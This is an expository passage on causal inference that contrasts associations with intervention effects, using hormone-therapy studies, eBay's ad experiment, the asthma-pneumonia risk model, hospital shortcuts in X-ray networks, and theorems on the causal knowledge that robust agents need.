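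Part of the explanation is which women take hormones. *Assessing observational studies of medical treatments* suggests that the choice depends heavily on women's ideas about youth and femininity, which may be correlated with unmeasured influences on health. It cites one study whose results resembled those of the trials after the researchers adjusted for socioeconomic status.

The result also depends on when the counting starts. Suppose that hormones double the risk of a heart attack in the first year and do nothing afterwards. Of 1,000 women who start, ten have a heart attack in the first year and five in each later year, compared with five every year among 1,000 non-users. A study that enrols women who have already taken hormones for a year will find five heart attacks a year in both groups and miss the harm. *Core Concepts in Pharmacoepidemiology* recommends studying new users to avoid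 this problem, because a comparison of current users with non-users does not correspond to any trial one could run.

Hernán, Alonso and colleagues, in *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, applied this idea to the Nurses' Health Study, one of the studies that had suggested a benefit. They compared nurses who started combined hormones with nurses who did not, and began follow-up at that point. The hazard ratio for coronary disease was 1.42 in the first two years and 0.96 over the whole follow-up. It was 0.84 for women within ten years of menopause and 1.12 for the others. All four confidence intervals included 1, but the large apparent benefit disappeared. Hernán and colleagues attribute most of the remaining difference from the trial to the women's time since menopause and the length of follow-up. Because they already knew the trial's result, the agreement is less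 impressive than a correct forecast would have been.

*Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk* notes that most women in the trial began treatment long after menopause, and that younger women may have a different risk. This "timing hypothesis" now influences practice. The US Food and Drug Administration removed its boxed warning from hormone products in November 2025. *Contemporary hormone therapy does not worsen cardiovascular risk* (Swain, 2026) reports on a long-term study that found no higher risk of heart attack, stroke, blood clots or death in women aged 45 to 59. VCU Health's *Hormone therapy use for hot flashes and night sweats* goes further and links early use to lower cardiovascular risk. Unless researchers assigned the treatment at random, this link may also reflect who chooses to take hormones.

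### Value for money: eBay's search advertising

An association can have the right sign and still lead to a bad purchase. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, studied the advertisements that eBay bought on search engines. A simple way to value them is to compare sales across regions and days with high and low advertising spending. The study also included an experiment on searches without eBay's name, in which eBay switched off the advertisements in about 30 per cent of US regional markets for 60 days.

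| Method | Return on investment | Extra revenue per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|
| Association between spending and sales | 4,173% | $42.73 |
| The same, adjusted for region and date | 1,632% | $17.32 |
| Experiment | −63% | $0.37 |

In all three rows, advertising goes with higher sales. But eBay needs to know whether a dollar of advertising brings in more than a dollar, and the adjusted association overstates the revenue from advertising almost fifty-fold. The confounder is people's intention to buy. Someone who searches for a guitar is more likely to see eBay's advertisement, and also more likely to buy a guitar on eBay even without seeing it. Adjusting for region and date removes effects such as that of Christmas, but not this difference between people.

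eBay's advertisements on searches for its own name had no measurable short-term benefit. When eBay switched them off, almost everyone who would have clicked on them clicked on the free link to eBay instead. Its advertisements on other searches did influence new and infrequent customers, but most of the money went on frequent customers, who would have bought anyway. These results are for a famous company over a short period, and a little-known shop may get much more for its money.

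### Safe use of a prediction: asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an American research project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

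A less accurate program that produced readable rules found that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a member of the project recalls asking the doctors about this rule. They considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually admitted such patients at once, often directly to intensive care, and this care worked so well that fewer of them died.

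Suppose that hospitals always give patients with asthma intensive care, that 5 per cent of these patients die, and that 20 per cent would die at home. The records correctly show a risk of 5 per cent. If a hospital takes this as a reason to send these patients home, their death rate rises to 20 per cent. Testing the model on other patients from the same hospitals would not reveal the danger, because those patients would have received intensive care too.

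The project did not use the neural networks on patients, so nobody was harmed. The researchers could have corrected the asthma problem, but they could not tell what else the networks had picked up. For example, pregnant women may also get more aggressive treatment, which would make pregnancy look protective. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a readable model on 14,199 of the project's patients and found the asthma pattern again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, and they suspect that more aggressive treatment explains this too.

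A list of associations was enough for doctors to notice the problem here, because they knew how hospitals treat asthma. Correcting the model is harder. Caruana and colleagues suggest setting the asthma term to zero or making it positive by hand. The right positive number depends on how patients with asthma fare without intensive care, and records contain little about that if hospitals almost always provide that care.

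### Transfer: X-rays from another hospital

A prediction can also fail when nobody is trying to change anything and the same program is used in a new place. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. A neural network trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two places and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

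The first figure was high partly because the network could recognise the hospital. At Mount Sinai 34.2 per cent of the images showed signs of pneumonia, compared with 1.2 per cent at the NIH. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A second network, trained to identify the hospital, was right for more than 99.9 per cent of images from these two. One of its cues was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left and right. When Zech and colleagues tested the pneumonia network on each hospital separately, so that recognising the hospital could not help, its AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

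To check that the hospital cue was responsible, they built five training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

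The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the networks did on images from the hospitals they were trained on. On images from Indiana, they did best when the hospital did not predict pneumonia at all. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia, but one would expect this pattern if the networks relied on the hospital. It is also stronger evidence than the original comparison, because Zech and colleagues changed the association between hospital and pneumonia themselves while keeping the total amount of pneumonia the same.

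Later researchers found the same problem. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospitals, and *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* observes that developers often overlook the weakness because they test on images from the same source as the training images. A cue can work at other hospitals without being a cause of the disease. Pneumonia produces a shadow on the lung in Indiana as well as in New York, whereas the link between a metal token and pneumonia depends on which patients each hospital X-rays.

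### What adapting to every change would require

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove how much causal knowledge a system needs to cope with such changes. Their "agent" can be a person or a program that makes decisions to achieve a high score. A shift is an intervention on the agent's surroundings, as when a doctor moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. The agent is told what has changed but cannot practise under the new conditions. According to the theorem, if an agent makes the best decision under every shift in a large set, its decisions are enough to work out the causal diagram and the probabilities of all the variables that affect its score.

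The earlier example of the drug that lowers survival shows how decisions can reveal an effect. A forecaster has to say whether a patient will live or die, and scores a point for being right. Everyone takes the drug, so 25 per cent survive, but a share s of the patients, chosen at random, also receives a perfect cure. The survival rate is

s + (1 − s) × 0.25,

which reaches one half when s = 1/3. An ideal forecaster switches from "die" to "live" at that point. If nobody takes the drug, 0.40 replaces 0.25 and the switch comes at s = 1/6. An onlooker who sees only these two switching points can calculate 0.25 and 0.40 from them. A forecaster who relied on the association, 0.74, would answer "live" even without the cure and be wrong three times in four.

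The proof uses mixtures of this kind for every relevant variable, and it needs several assumptions.

- The shifts include interventions on all the variables in the environment, even those the agent can't observe, and random mixtures of such interventions.
- The decision does not change the environment. A diagnosis meets this condition, but a prescription doesn't.
- The best decision is not the same under all circumstances.
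- The environment is not one of the rare, finely tuned cases in which a variable never affects the expected score. As in the theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues, these cases have measure zero.

Richens and Everitt also allow for imperfect agents. If the agent's expected score falls slightly short of the best possible, the reconstructed probabilities are slightly wrong, and weak causal links may be missing. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to find nearly optimal decisions.

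"Must have learned" means that someone could reconstruct a causal model from the agent's decisions. The agent need not store anything that looks like a diagram. The theorem does not imply that an agent can get interventional knowledge from records alone. Richens and Everitt point out that no training method can produce such an agent if the training data and assumptions do not identify the causal model. The reconstructed model answers questions on the first two rungs but does not settle those on the third.

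No real system handles every possible shift, and an X-ray program only needs to work in other hospitals. Richens and Everitt expect that agents which handle fewer shifts have learned less of the causal model, but their theorem does not establish how much less. According to *General agents contain world models* (2025), their result hints at a ladder for agents, in which different abilities require different degrees of causal knowledge. That paper adds a similar theorem for agents that pursue goals over many steps, and shows that an agent concerned only with the next step need not have learned how its actions change the world. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) continues this work with theorems about decisions under uncertainty.

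### Umbrellas and rain dances

Many decisions do not require an agent of this kind. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, compare an official who considers paying for a rain dance during a drought with one who sees clouds and wonders whether to take an umbrella. The first needs to know whether dancing causes rain. The second needs only the chance of rain. Let X₀ be the action, Y the outcome and π the payoff, which depends on both. The benefit of a little more of the action is then

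dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀).

The first term is the direct value of the action. An umbrella's value depends on how much it rains, so estimating this term requires a prediction of Y. The second term contains the effect of the action on the outcome, so estimating it requires causal knowledge. For an umbrella, the second term is zero because an umbrella does not affect the rain. For a rain dance, the first term is zero because the dance has no value apart from any rain it brings.

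Kleinberg and colleagues' real example is hip and knee replacement. Recovery is painful and takes months, so the operation is futile if the patient dies soon afterwards for other reasons. They took 98,090 patients in Medicare, the American insurance programme for older people, and used 3,305 facts from before the operation to predict death between one and twelve months after it. Overall, 4.2 per cent died in that period. Among the 1 per cent with the highest predicted risk, 43.5 per cent died according to the paper's table, though its text gives 56. They estimate that giving the operations of the riskiest 10 per cent to other eligible patients would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year and redirect 158 million dollars. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would not have died.

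Deciding whom to operate on doesn't require knowing why a patient is likely to die, but it still depends on causal assumptions. The decision can rest on an association because Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with the causal questions first. They left out deaths in the first month because the operation itself may have caused them, and they took the benefit of surgery to survivors as known. They also checked whether the patients most likely to die had more to gain from surgery, using signs such as visits to a doctor for joint pain, and found no significant difference.

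Bail is a similar problem, since a judge has to predict whether a defendant will commit a crime if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues estimate that an algorithm could reduce every category of crime while jailing a smaller share of African-Americans and Hispanics. This required them to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released, which no record shows. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms* (2024), Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan rate the benefits of such tools in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education so highly that they call them a "free lunch". They see this as a reason for more research and careful evaluation, not for immediate large-scale use.

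### When observational estimates match trials

Even a question about an intervention does not always need a new experiment. *Concordance of Results from Randomized and Observational Analyses within the Same Study* notes that systematic reviews generally find good agreement between observational studies and trials. In one of those reviews, however, the odds ratios from the two kinds of study differed by more than 50 per cent for 62 per cent of topics. Both findings can be true, because odds ratios of 0.60 and 0.95 point in the same direction but imply very different benefits. Hormone therapy is also not the only case where observational studies plainly failed. They suggested that antioxidants prevent cancer and that B vitamins prevent heart disease, but later trials found no benefit or even harm.

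The results depend on what counts as agreement. Tai, Grey and Bolland (2014), in *Results of Observational Studies*, collected 2,007 associations from publications of the Nurses' Health Study and counted a result as confirmed only if it was within 0.15 of the trial's. Trials had tested only 19 of the associations for the three diseases examined, and at most a quarter of these agreed. This standard is strict, since it treats 0.80 and 0.96 as disagreeing, but a patient deciding whether to take a daily pill for years might think it fair.

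Confounding and errors in study design can both make observational results differ from trial results. *Bias in Observational Studies of the Association between Menopausal Hormone Therapy* applied observational methods to breast cancer data from the Women's Health Initiative trial. The hazard ratio rose from 1.10 to 1.27 with a different start and length of follow-up, to 1.48 when women in the comparison group began taking hormones during the study, and to 1.68 when the length of use was recorded in retrospect. Analysts can avoid such errors by planning an observational study as if it were a trial. This does not remove unmeasured differences between people who choose a treatment and people who don't, so an observational estimate is most credible where the reasons for treatment are known and recorded.

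### What the action would change

Before relying on an association, one can ask which action it is meant to inform and whether that action would change how the inputs arise. When eBay cuts its advertising budget, for example, spending stops following shoppers' interest, so the old association between spending and sales no longer applies. Carrying an umbrella does not affect the clouds, so the association between clouds and rain can still inform the decision to carry one.

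For the pneumonia model, the question must cover unrecorded inputs, such as the care that patients with a history of asthma used to receive. Sending a patient home does not change that history, but it does change the care. For the X-ray network, the relevant change is the move to a hospital with different machines and patients. An association may still hold after such a move, but somebody has to test it at the new hospital before relying on it.

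Whether a prediction is enough to act on depends on the action. Caruana and colleagues also built a model of which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of leaving, and the number of recent hospital stays was among its strongest predictors. A hospital can use the model to forecast how many beds it will need. But if a manager tried to reduce returns by turning sick people away, the count of stays would fall without the patients becoming any healthier. A nurse's use of the model to decide whom to telephone falls between these two cases. The model predicts who is likely to return, but telephoning those patients first makes sense only if a call helps them at least as much as it helps others, which is a claim about the call's effect.

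A rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change is asking about an intervention, so an association is not enough. The test fits blame for a single injury less well. A verdict does not change how the injury arose, but the court still needs a counterfactual. The test therefore applies to decisions about what to do next, where the value of the action depends on future outcomes.

The answer to a what-question can also change once people act on the predictions. Kleinberg and colleagues mention city officials who use predictions to choose which restaurants to inspect. If the predictions draw on online reviews, the first round of inspections doesn't change the reviews. Once owners learn how the city chooses, they have a reason to influence their reviews instead of cleaning their kitchens. The city can detect this by continuing to inspect some restaurants at random and comparing the results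 with the predictions.
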